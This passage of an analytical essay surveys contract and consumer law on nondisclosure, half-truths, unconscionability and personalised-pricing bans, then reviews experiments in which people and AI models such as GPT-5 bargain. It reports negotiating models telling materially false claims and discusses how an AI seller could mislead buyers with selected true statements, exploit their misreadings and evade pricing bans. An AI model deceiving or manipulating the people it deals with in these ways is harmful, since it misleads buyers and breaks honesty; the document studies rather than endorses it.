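Courts enforce most bargains without asking whether the price was fair, so the AI in the earlier examples could usually keep its gains. But courts sometimes undo a deal in which nobody lied, used force or broke a contract. Their decision depends largely on what the stronger side knew and whether the weaker side had a real choice.

### Tobacco, oats and silence

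The leading American case on silence in bargaining is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). On the evening of 18 February 1815, Hector Organ was bargaining in New Orleans with the firm of Laidlaw & Co. for 111 hogsheads of tobacco. That night, messengers brought news that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Organ heard it early the next morning from the brother of one of the messengers and went to see Francis Girault, a partner in the firm. Girault hadn't heard, and asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ bought the tobacco for $7,544.69 without telling him about the treaty. The news raised the tobacco's value by 30% to 50%, a gain of roughly $2,300 to $3,800.

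Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He thought it would be hard to set proper limits to such a duty "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither side could say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other", and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had. Laidlaw's lawyer argued that silence after a direct question amounted to a false answer. Organ's lawyer replied that Girault could as easily have taken the silence for a yes, and should have insisted on an answer.

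Marshall's reason for allowing silence applies poorly to a superhuman seller. The peace news was on a public handbill by eight o'clock that Sunday, so Girault could have had it too. A buyer has no comparable way of finding out what an AI has inferred from millions of service records. But Organ's lawyer also argued that a rule requiring equality would be unworkable, because people are never equally informed, "either of facts or of the inferences from such facts".

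A footnote in the case describes a much older version of the dispute. Cicero imagined a merchant who reaches famine-stricken Rhodes with a cargo of grain and knows that many more grain ships are close behind. The Stoic Diogenes thought the merchant could keep quiet and sell at the current price, but his pupil Antipater disagreed. The French jurist Pothier sided with Antipater as a matter of conscience. He argued that if grain sells for 100 livres today and the seller knows it will fetch 20 in two days, the seller can't honestly believe he is giving the buyer 100 livres' worth. But Pothier accepted that no court would help the buyer.

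English judges reached a similar result in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), where a buyer refused some oats because they were new and he had thought they were old. According to ICLR's summary, a seller's "passive acquiescence" in the buyer's "self-deception" doesn't let the buyer escape the contract. Chief Justice Cockburn said the question was not what "a man of scrupulous morality or nice honour" would do.

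The court distinguished between two mistakes a buyer can make. If he merely believes the oats are old, he must pay, even if the seller knows he is wrong. But if he believes the seller is *promising* old oats, and the seller knows it, the seller can't hold him to a contract for new ones. Suppose a buyer thinks the AI's machine will last ten years and the AI knows it will last three. The AI can stay silent and still enforce the sale if she has only misjudged the machine, but not if it knows she believes it has guaranteed ten years. A seller that models its customers closely would usually know which mistake a buyer was making.

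### When silence counts as a false statement

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) summarises American contract law. It was published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. Three of its sections deal with misleading someone without telling a lie.

Section 159 defines a misrepresentation as an assertion that doesn't accord with the facts, and the commentary counts half-truths as misrepresentations. If a seller truthfully says that a machine passed inspection in March but doesn't mention that it broke down in April, the statement falsely implies that nothing has changed. Section 160 covers concealment. A seller who paints a basement floor to hide a cracked foundation has in effect asserted that there is no crack.

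Under section 161, silence about a known fact counts as denying that fact in only four situations:

- The fact is needed to correct something the party said earlier.
- The other side is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal, and keeping quiet would violate good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing.
- The other side is mistaken about what a written contract contains or what its effect is.
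- The two have a relationship of trust that entitles the other side to know.

The third situation could matter a great deal to the buyer who pays 90 for the machine and overlooks a service fee of 30. If the AI knows that she has misread the contract, its silence counts as a false statement about the terms, and she may be able to cancel. An ordinary seller can plausibly say that he did not know what she had overlooked, but the better an AI predicts people's mistakes, the harder it is for its owner to claim this. A seller might therefore prefer not to know which customers misread its contracts, and keep whichever clauses turn out to be profitable.

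This rule helps a borrower much less if she has read the contract correctly and her only mistake is expecting to repay early.

The second situation depends on what counts as fair dealing, and the *Restatement* is lenient toward the better-informed party. Under its commentary, a party generally doesn't have to make up for the other's inexperience or bad judgment. In one of its examples, a buyer who learns from government surveys that land contains valuable minerals may buy it without telling the owner about them.

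House sellers have lost much of their freedom to keep quiet about what they know. In 1942 the highest court of Massachusetts, in *Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, denied a remedy to a buyer whose seller had not mentioned termites. In 1985 the Florida Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. Davis*, a case about a leaking roof, that sellers must disclose facts they know that materially affect a home's value and that the buyer can't readily see. Many states now require sellers to fill in a disclosure form.

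The strictest duties fall on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. A trustee who buys from a beneficiary must offer fair terms, and the beneficiary must understand all the relevant facts that the trustee knows or should know. An AI seller would normally owe its customers no such duties. An AI assistant that advised a customer while earning a commission from the seller would be a harder case, because the customer might reasonably have trusted it to act for her.

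### Knowledge that someone paid for

Anthony Kronman, a law professor at Yale, tried to explain these differences in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). He argued that people who gain knowledge through a deliberate and costly search should be free to keep it secret, because otherwise they would stop searching. A mining company, for example, would soon stop looking for ore if it had to tell every landowner what it had found. Someone who overhears valuable news on a bus wasn't searching for it, so making him share it doesn't discourage searching. Kronman thought courts should apply this rule to whole categories of information, since they can't easily investigate how each person learned each fact. Homeowners mostly find termites by living in the house, and would look for them anyway to protect it, so a duty to disclose termites does little to discourage them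 from looking.

An AI's knowledge doesn't fit neatly into the categories of information found through costly search and information acquired by chance. Suppose a company spends 10 million building a system that predicts from a machine's service records when it will fail. The system is the product of an expensive search, but each further prediction for a buyer's machine costs almost nothing. Some of the system's information is also a by-product of selling, such as the discovery after ten thousand sales that a certain bearing fails in damp workshops.

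Nobody would build the system if they had to give away every prediction, so Kronman's argument justifies letting the company profit from its predictions, but only by enough to get the system built. Over a million sales, an extra 10 per sale repays the 10 million cost of building it. If keeping quiet about failing bearings brings in 30 per sale, the company didn't need the other 20, unless it also had to cover the cost of similar projects that failed.

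The argument also treats all costly knowledge alike, although some of it benefits society much less than the rest. Predicting failures can prevent breakdowns. Learning about the peace treaty an hour early mostly moved money from one merchant to another. Learning that a particular buyer would pay 100 also mostly moves money, except where it lets the AI sell to people who couldn't afford a single price set for everyone. An AI company might spend heavily on all three kinds of knowledge.

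The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1994 that it also matters which side has the knowledge. A seller who must reveal what it finds can still charge more for the machines that turn out well, so it still has a reason to inspect them. But a buyer who must reveal that there is ore under the land has to pay for the ore. This suggests that an AI seller could bear a broad duty to disclose defects and still have a reason to look for them, while the same duty would cost an AI buyer much more.

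### Bluffs the law allows and truths it punishes

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others. But according to comment 2, under the usual conventions of negotiation, estimates of price or value and claims about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as such statements. A lawyer whose client would take 70 can therefore usually say that the client won't go below 90, although formally fair exchange forbids this bluff.

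This tolerance covers bluffing about one's own intentions but generally not inventing facts. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that someone else had offered a much higher rent. The Massachusetts court held that the tenant could sue if this was a lie.

Consumer law is stricter than a ban on lying, because even a true statement can break it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. In the 1980s Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk, which was true. But processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and the FTC found that the advertisements misled people about how much was left.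 An appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. European law similarly treats true information as misleading if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, and it also covers leaving out important facts.

| What the AI does | Does it break a rule against lying? | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Says it can't go below 90 when it would take 70 | Yes | Often tolerated in American negotiation |
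| Invents a rival bid of 95 | Yes | Fraud |
| Gives a consumer true facts that create a false impression | No | Deceptive |
| Paints over a crack and says nothing | No | Same as a false statement |
| Says nothing about a hidden defect in a house | No | Unlawful in many states |
| Says nothing about news that will move the market | No | Usually lawful |

A seller that followed both sets of rules would have to give up several of the subtler tactics. It could still use the blurred test from the theory of persuasion, because it tells everyone how the test works and so leaves no false impression to correct. If many customers misunderstood the explanation, a regulator might disagree.

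### Whose knowledge counts when a program trades

Many of these rules depend on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as a party's knowledge when computer programs make the contract.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using B2C2's own software. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off market data, and the exchange's software began forced sales from some other customers' accounts. B2C2's program sold those customers ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04. B2C2's programmer had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price when there was too little data. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

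No human knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the court looked at what the programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the software until the trades. He hadn't expected anyone to trade at such prices by mistake, so B2C2 hadn't knowingly taken advantage of an error, and it won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those prices, and he believed such a trader would have recognised a serious mistake at once.

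The programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so it made sense to ask what the person who wrote the rules knew. The same test could leave a large gap in protection when an AI learns for itself, because the AI may work out that a buyer has misread her contract even though none of its developers has heard of her. If only the developers' knowledge counts, the company didn't know about her mistake, and its silence isn't a false statement. Mance's approach would protect her better, as would treating whatever the AI works out as known to the company that uses it. *Quoine* doesn't settle which approach applies to AIs that learn.

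### Terms too harsh to enforce

An American court can refuse to enforce a contract, or part of one, that it finds unconscionable. The best-known case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on instalments from the same store for years. Under the contract, the store spread each payment across everything she still owed for, so she didn't fully own any item until she had paid for all of them. In 1962 the store sold her a stereo for $514.95, even though it knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month. When she stopped paying, the store tried to take back the earlier purchases too.

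The appeals court in Washington defined unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one party together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. Either a complicated contract or a large gap in bargaining power can show that someone had no meaningful choice. The court sent the case back so the trial judge could decide whether the contract met the test.

Courts have occasionally applied the doctrine to the price itself. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a salesman had sold a couple on welfare a freezer worth at most $300 for $900 before credit charges, and a New York court reduced what they owed. By comparison, a court is very unlikely to object to the AI's sale of its machine at 99, even though it leaves the buyer almost none of the surplus.

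The rules on economic duress deal with threats. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier refused to keep delivering parts for Navy radar sets unless Loral paid more for them and gave it a second contract. Loral couldn't find another supplier in time, so it gave in, then sued and won back the increase. But the supplier had threatened to break an existing contract, and formally fair exchange already forbids breaking contracts. Refusing to make a new deal except at a high price usually isn't duress, however badly the other side needs the deal.

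### Bargains made in an emergency

Courts have interfered more readily with bargains made during rescues at sea. In 1849 the whaling ship *Richmond* ran aground on a barren coast near the Bering Strait with a valuable cargo of oil. Three other whalers arrived, and the captain of the *Richmond* held an auction in which they bought oil for a dollar a barrel or less. He agreed to every sale, and would have been worse off if the others had sailed away. But in *Post v. Jones* (1857), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the auction as a valid sale, because there had been "no market, no money, no competition". The rescuers received a reward for salvage instead.

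In salvage cases, judges decide how to divide the gains from a rescue, which they rarely do in other kinds of cases. They try to award rescuers enough to make rescue worthwhile without letting them take everything they save. The same reasoning could apply to the AI that waits until a buyer's old machine fails and then charges her 100, but salvage law covers only property in danger at sea or on other waters.

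Many American states have price-gouging laws that limit prices in an emergency. After an official declares an emergency, California generally forbids sellers to raise the price of covered goods, such as food, fuel and building materials, by more than 10%. If the machine were a covered good and the AI had been selling it at 85, the AI could usually charge at most 93.50. But these laws would not restrict an AI that times its offers to each customer's private troubles, because officials don't declare an emergency when a single workshop's machine breaks down.

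### Personalised prices

Most of the doctrines above let a seller charge each buyer a different price. Legislators have begun to restrict the use of personal data to set these prices, which critics call surveillance pricing.

Since May 2022, the European Union has required a trader selling online to tell the consumer, before the purchase, if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. The trader doesn't have to say how it personalised the price or what other people pay.

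New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act works similarly. It requires sellers to show the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Volokh 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*). The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that this requirement violated shops' freedom of speech. Federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October 2025, Stempel reported for Reuters, and the law took effect that November. By February 2026 the retailers' appeal was before a higher court, where EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the state.

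The notice gives a buyer a reason to look elsewhere, but its wording is the same whether the algorithm raised or lowered her price. Connecticut will require a more informative notice from online sellers that its own ban doesn't cover. According to the National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, from July 2027 they will generally have to write "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", so the buyer will know that she could have paid less.

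Several places have gone further and banned the practice for at least some goods:

| Place | What the law covers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Higher food prices for a specific consumer, at large food shops and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail sellers and delivery services | From 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and related products | From 1 August 2027 |
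| New York State | Most consumer goods and services | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor's signature |
| New York City | Most consumer goods and services | Passed on 12 November 2026, to take effect a year after the mayor signs |

California came close to joining them. Both houses of its legislature passed a bill, but the Assembly didn't hold the required final vote before the session ended (Novak 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). The federal government has no such ban, but in August the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy to use its existing powers against unfair or deceptive personalised prices (Mondaq, *New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries*).

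How much these bans limit a capable seller depends heavily on their details. Maryland's legislators dropped wording that would have stopped shops from using personal data to charge a *group* of consumers more. In the earlier pricing example, a seller could take more than 90% of the surplus by sorting buyers into ten groups. If courts read the Maryland law as allowing group prices, it would barely reduce the gains of a seller that sorts people well.

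Discounts create a similar problem. An AI that may not raise anyone's price can set a list price of 100 for everybody and give a discount of 30 to buyers who would pay only 70, which has the same result as charging each group its reservation price. All these laws allow some discounts, because people like loyalty schemes and reductions for the elderly. The New York City bill is more careful than most. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains that a shop may base a discount on a customer's purchases there, but may not combine them with other personal data. Customers can also ask what data went into their price. Even so, a seller with a good model might learn a lot about what a customer would pay from her purchase history alone.

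The bans may also violate the First Amendment. On 29 September 2026 the federal judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law against landlords' use of shared rent-setting software. She held that the software's price recommendations were commercial speech, so the state had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goals. She found that the state would probably fail to show this, though she called it a "close call". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026), thinks this reasoning could threaten other laws that restrict pricing recommendations, including New York State's proposed ban. Rakoff's ruling suggests that laws requiring only a factual notice are safer.

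### Where legal protection runs out

The law places the fewest limits on the advantages that matter most in bargaining theory. An AI may wait as long as it likes, make a final offer, or commit to a price in advance, and courts won't consider whether it was more patient than the buyer.

Courts are stricter about advantages that one party takes after signing. In *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991), a tenant asked its landlord to finance some improvements without mentioning a clause that let the tenant buy the property cheaply if talks about financing failed. The landlord, apparently having forgotten the clause, refused to negotiate. Judge Richard Posner wrote that people may profit from superior knowledge of the market when they make a contract, but that deliberately exploiting a partner's oversight about the contract itself can be bad faith. This would help a firm whose AI supplier deliberately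 exploited a clause the firm had overlooked, but not the firm that needed a software update its contract didn't cover, because courts rarely use good faith to set a price that the parties never discussed.

Antitrust law can apply to an exclusive contract that shuts out a rival, but courts look at how much of the market the contract closes off. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a twenty-year exclusive contract that affected less than 1% of the relevant coal market.

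| How the AI gains | How far the law reaches |
|---|---|
| Patience, final offers and commitment | Hardly at all |
| Knowing what a buyer would pay | Disclosure in some places, bans for some consumer sales |
| Knowing more about the market | Hardly at all, except in relationships of trust |
| Knowing about hidden defects | Strong duties in many home sales, uneven elsewhere |
| Terms that the buyer misreads | Quite far, if someone can prove what the AI knew or that consumers were misled |
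| The buyer's wrong forecast of her own behaviour | Mainly the most one-sided terms |
| Gaps in a contract after the buyer has invested | Deliberate traps, but seldom a high price for something new |
| Exclusive deals that keep out a rival | When they close off a large part of the market |
| Offers timed to a private emergency | Little outside rescues at sea |

Apart from the new pricing laws, these rules mostly address deals that leave people worse off than if they had refused. They leave the AI largely free to take nearly all the surplus from a buyer who understands the deal and has nowhere else to buy.

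A buyer who has legal rights may still not use them. Few people would sue over a loss of 20, even though an AI that causes a million such losses gains 20 million. The buyer would have to rely on a class action or a public agency, and several of the new laws leave her only the agency. Under Maryland's pricing law, for example, consumers can't sue, and the state must give a shop 45 days to correct a violation before bringing a case. An AI that can rewrite its pricing software overnight could respond to each notice by switching to a slightly different practice.

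## Laboratory experiments: people facing unequal offers and AI bargainers

Courts would mostly let the AI sell its machine at 99.99, and a buyer who cared only about money would accept, but many people would refuse. Experimenters have measured for decades how often people turn down unequal offers, and they have recently started studying how people bargain with AI systems.

### When people refuse money

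In the ultimatum game, one of two strangers proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. The take-it-or-leave-it offer really is final, because the experimenter ends the game.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first such experiment in 1982. The students offered 37% of the money on average, and 32% when they played again a week later. In 2004 Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined the results of 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%. Responders refused 16% of offers, and they refused low offers much more often than equal ones. If the AI gave its buyer 40% of the surplus, the machine would cost her 84.

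Some proposers want to be fair, but even a purely selfish one would avoid offering too little. When the stakes are small, responders typically refuse about half of the offers below 20% of the surplus. The table shows how much an AI would keep on average from a surplus of 100, using two sets of made-up acceptance rates. The first set roughly matches small-stakes experiments, and the second describes people who seldom refuse.

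| Share offered to the person | Often refuses: accepts | AI keeps on average | Seldom refuses: accepts | AI keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 40% | 95% | 57 | 100% | 60 |
| 30% | 80% | 56 | 99% | 69 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 | 97% | 78 |
| 10% | 25% | 23 | 90% | 81 |

If people often refuse low offers, the AI does best by offering about 40%, close to what human proposers offer. If they seldom refuse, it does best by offering 10% or less. It would do even better if it could predict the least each person would accept.

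People seem more willing to accept low offers when the stakes are higher. In an experiment published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues had villagers in north-east India divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth several months' wages. Low offers are normally too rare to study, so the researchers worded the instructions to encourage them. Responders were less likely to refuse the same low percentage when the sum was larger, and refusals came close to zero for the largest sum.

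This puts people at a disadvantage in their largest deals. Someone who turns down 20% of the surplus gives up 8 on the AI's machine, but 8,000 on a house with a surplus of 40,000. People resist most on small purchases, where they have the least to lose, though that resistance could still limit an AI that earns its money from millions of small sales.

Responders in these games also know how much money there is to divide. In 1996 Rachel Croson found that proposers offered less to responders who didn't know the total. Similarly, a buyer who doesn't know the AI's costs can't tell how the gains are split, so she can't resent the split.

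### Holding out over many rounds

Refusing may work better for a person who deals with the other side repeatedly, because the other side can learn to offer more. But the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the other side can use some strategies to teach the person to give in.

Press and Dyson studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. They found strategies that let a player fix the ratio between the two players' long-run average earnings above 1, whatever the other player does. If the ratio is three to one, a partner who always cooperates averages 1.91 per round, and the player using the strategy averages 3.73. The partner would earn less by cooperating less, so a partner who cares only about money always cooperates.

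Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate, but the strategies involve no force or false statements. A player using one only sets the chance of cooperating in the next round based on what both players did in the last one.

In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against computer programs that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate programs earned more than every person they played against, but less than the generous programs, because people withheld some cooperation even though doing so cost them money.

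Two years later, Zhijian Wang and colleagues got a different result by making the games much longer and telling people that their opponent was a computer. Extortionate programs then earned more than generous ones, and people eventually cooperated about as much with both. People may see less point in punishing a machine that will never feel ashamed or change its strategy. If so, a negotiator that customers know is an AI, and that deals with the same customer for years, could take more than the shorter experiment suggests.

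### Three rounds with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested whether people treat a language model differently from a person. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants played ten rounds of a bargaining game, either with each other or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

In each round, two players divided 100 points in up to three stages. The first player made an offer. If the responder refused it, she made a counter-offer, and if the first player refused that, he made a final offer. With each further stage, the first player's points lost 40% of their value and the responder's lost 60% (discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4).

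We can work out what two purely selfish players would do by reasoning backward from the third and last stage, where the first player can offer almost nothing and keep nearly all 100 points. In the second stage, the prospect of those points is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to him, so the responder has to offer him 60 and can keep 40. In the first stage, the prospect of those 40 points is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to her, so he should offer her 16 and keep 84, and she should accept. With no limit on the number of stages, Rubinstein's formula would give him 79.

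Nobody came close to this on average, and neither did the AI:

| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI that may earn money for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| AI's usual opening offer | | 40 | 40 |
| How often people accepted opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Points a person earned when going first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
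| Points a person earned when going second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

GPT-5.4 offered the responder 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. When Fu and colleagues later asked the model to explain such offers, it correctly noted in one answer that the responder would do better by accepting any offer of 17 or more than by refusing, but it still offered 40. The model also refused low offers when accepting would have earned it more. It accepted an offer of 24 only 30% of the time, and after refusing it usually proposed to keep 40, which by then was worth only 16 to it.

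As a result, people earned slightly more against the AI than against each other, averaging 46.5 points a round instead of 44.7 across both roles. The researchers had given GPT-5.4 the rules but no advice on strategy, so the experiment shows how an ordinary language model bargains by default. It provides little evidence of how much a system designed to maximise its gains could take.

In this experiment, a responder who turned down 40 points couldn't gain by it, because even all 100 points in the next stage would have been worth only 40 to her. About one person in seven still refused the AI's unequal offers. But refusing 40 points put only 160 yen, or about a dollar, at risk on average, because each point was worth 40 yen and only one of the ten rounds counted for payment. In the last five rounds almost everyone accepted the AI's unequal offers, while people facing other people were significantly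 more likely to keep refusing.

In the version shown in the last column, there was a 50% chance that a participant's payment would depend on the points an AI had earned in somebody else's game, so refusing the AI's offer could cost a fellow participant money. Refusals of unequal offers fell from 14% to 2.4%. Concern for the other person is a plausible explanation, because the rule also halved the money that responders themselves would lose, on average, by refusing. But when people made the opening offers, they gave the AI hardly any more than before.

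Nearly every commercial AI earns money for someone and could truthfully say so. An AI that said its profits went to a children's hospital might get fewer refusals than one that said nothing. The effect could be weaker if the profits went to shareholders, since the participants in Osaka were protecting people much like themselves.

Results from other experiments conflict on how people treat AI bargainers. Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. In experiments published by Erlei and colleagues in 2022, many responders preferred to face a human, even at a cost. Shen and Jin found in 2024 that shoppers' counter-offers stayed closer to the asking price when an algorithm set it, because they thought its prices were more accurate and better informed. This effect was stronger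 among shoppers from poorer backgrounds. An AI known to be very capable might benefit from that belief even when its price is simply high.

### GPT-5 against business students

The players in Osaka could only exchange numbers. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students from negotiation courses at an elite American business school negotiated with GPT-5 in ordinary written conversation for up to six rounds. Neither side knew the other's outside option.

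| | Price of a property | Job offer with seven issues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions analysed | 68 | 40 |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's share of the surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Students' share | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| 95% confidence interval for students' share | 35.5% to 44.2% | 44.5% to 62.9% |

In the property negotiation, the two sides' reservation prices were $200,000 apart in play money, and GPT-5 took about $120,600 of that surplus. In half the sessions, the researchers added software that kept notes on the student's offers and planned each message. GPT-5 took 62.4% of the surplus with this software and 58.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

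These figures cover only sessions that ended in a deal. In the full sample, 7 of 89 property negotiations failed. If the shares were the same across all deals, GPT-5 captured just under 56% of the available surplus, the students captured just under 37%, and the rest was lost.

The students were always sellers, so being the buyer may have helped GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues didn't have students negotiate the property case with each other, which would have shown how much a human buyer gets. They had AI models haggle with each other over a contractor's quote, a case with the same structure. They estimate that the model in one of the two roles there gets roughly 60% of the surplus even when both models are equally skilled. If the property case favours the buyer as much, that could account for all of GPT-5's lead over the students.

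The incentives may have mattered too. Students earned course credit and had to analyse their performance in writing, but the only money was a $200 lottery prize for completed deals. A student who wanted a chance at the prize was better off accepting a poor price than walking away. Zhu and colleagues reply by citing a review of 74 experiments, which found that the size of financial incentives makes little difference to average behaviour in bargaining, and a study in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators.

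In the job negotiation, the students' slightly larger share could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for GPT-5's average share runs from 37% to about 56%, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for GPT-5 but not a modest one. The students did better than in the property case, but they had just had a lesson on such negotiations, did the task at home, and played both roles. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't show that people are safer when a deal has many parts.

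Both contracts were also very simple. Nobody had to read long terms, predict their own behaviour or invest before agreeing on a price, so GPT-5 could not use the methods that let a seller take more than the whole surplus. Its advantage came from negotiating a price in conversation. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

In *Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), human retailers bargained with AI suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, most results were similar to those between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers in a fixed format. A retailer who can't ask questions or argue may find it harder to notice that a price doesn't allow for her risk. If so, an AI that designs its own ordering page could gain by not giving retailers a way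 to chat.

### A larger surplus to divide

A capable AI can also make the surplus larger, so people may gain even if their share shrinks. In another job-offer exercise, Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of students with pairs of AI models. The 23 student pairs reached 87% of the largest possible surplus on average, and pairs of GPT-5 reached 96%, because the models were better at giving way on issues that mattered less to them in return for gains on issues that mattered more.

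Suppose an AI could achieve the same 96% when dealing with a person. With an average human partner, she would get half of 87.4%, or 43.7%. She would do equally well with 45.5% of the AI's larger surplus, so the AI could take up to 54.5% without leaving her worse off. A very lopsided split would leave her worse off even if the AI reached the full 100%, because she would still need 43.7% of it.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement. In its experiment, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player knew only their own values for the chips. Groups of language models played the same games, as did groups of statistical programs that calculated which trades the others were likely to accept. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and the language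 model GPT-4o achieved 62%. The statistical programs achieved 74% to 80% across all versions.

The statistical programs proposed trades that strongly favoured themselves, and they often refused each other's proposals. They still did best as a group, which suggests that hard bargaining doesn't have to waste the gains from trade if each refusal helps the proposer work out what the other side will accept. But Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their experiment can't show how much such a program would take from people. People might also get annoyed after several greedy proposals and refuse a good one.

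### What lying adds

If GPT-5 beat the students by lying, an AI that kept to formally fair exchange might do worse. Zhu and colleagues measured lying in thousands of negotiations between AI models, though not in the sessions with students. Another AI system read the conversations and counted materially false claims. The figures below are for models without the planning software:

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, several issues | Lies per 100 messages, price only | Share of the surplus, price only |
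|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 50 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 35 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 29 | 63.1% |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 21 | 52.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 3 | 12 | 45.2% |

Several models lied more when they negotiated only over price, possibly because the other side can't check claims about costs or rival quotes. But the model that lied most in this table took the smallest share. With the planning software, GPT-5 lied less than half as often in price negotiations, 13 times per 100 messages, and still took a 60.3% share against other models using the same software.

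Across 3,270 deals negotiated over several issues, a model that told one more lie per message than its opponent took only about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. That is an enormous difference in honesty, and a more typical one was associated with a gain of less than 2 points. For the machine with a surplus of 40, that would change the price by about 0.75. This is only a correlation, and it excludes price-only negotiations, where lies were often more common. Still, it gives no sign that a ban on lying would greatly reduce a skilled negotiator's share.

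A ban on false statements also leaves room for misleading true ones. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used machine has ever broken down, and the AI replies that it has started every morning this month. Todd Rogers and colleagues, who call this tactic paltering, found in 2017 that it was common in negotiations and that many people preferred it to lying outright. Negotiators who paltered tended to get more than those who told the plain truth, but they were also more likely to end without a deal and to damage their reputations. People who discovered they had been misled felt deceived, especially if they had asked a direct question, while those who had misled them pointed out that their statements were true.

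An AI would risk less damage to its reputation if it told each customer a different set of true statements, because customers would have trouble spotting a pattern. Some of those statements would still be unlawful half-truths.

AI systems can already change people's opinions in conversation. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and giving them better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers attributed much of this to the models' ability to produce large amounts of relevant information quickly. They also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasiveness also reduced accuracy.

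Changing someone's view on a political issue is different from getting her to pay 95 for a machine, so the percentages don't carry over to prices. A ban on false statements might have made those models less persuasive, if they had turned to doubtful claims after running short of sound ones. But a far more capable AI would know many more true facts and could pick the ones most likely to convince a particular buyer.

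## Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other

A buyer who expects an AI seller to out-argue her can send an AI agent to negotiate for her without asking her to approve each offer. How much this helps depends on how capable her agent is compared with the AI seller. Researchers have had models of different strengths bargain with each other, which gives fairly direct evidence of how much a gap in capability affects how the gains from trade are split.

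### A better model on one side

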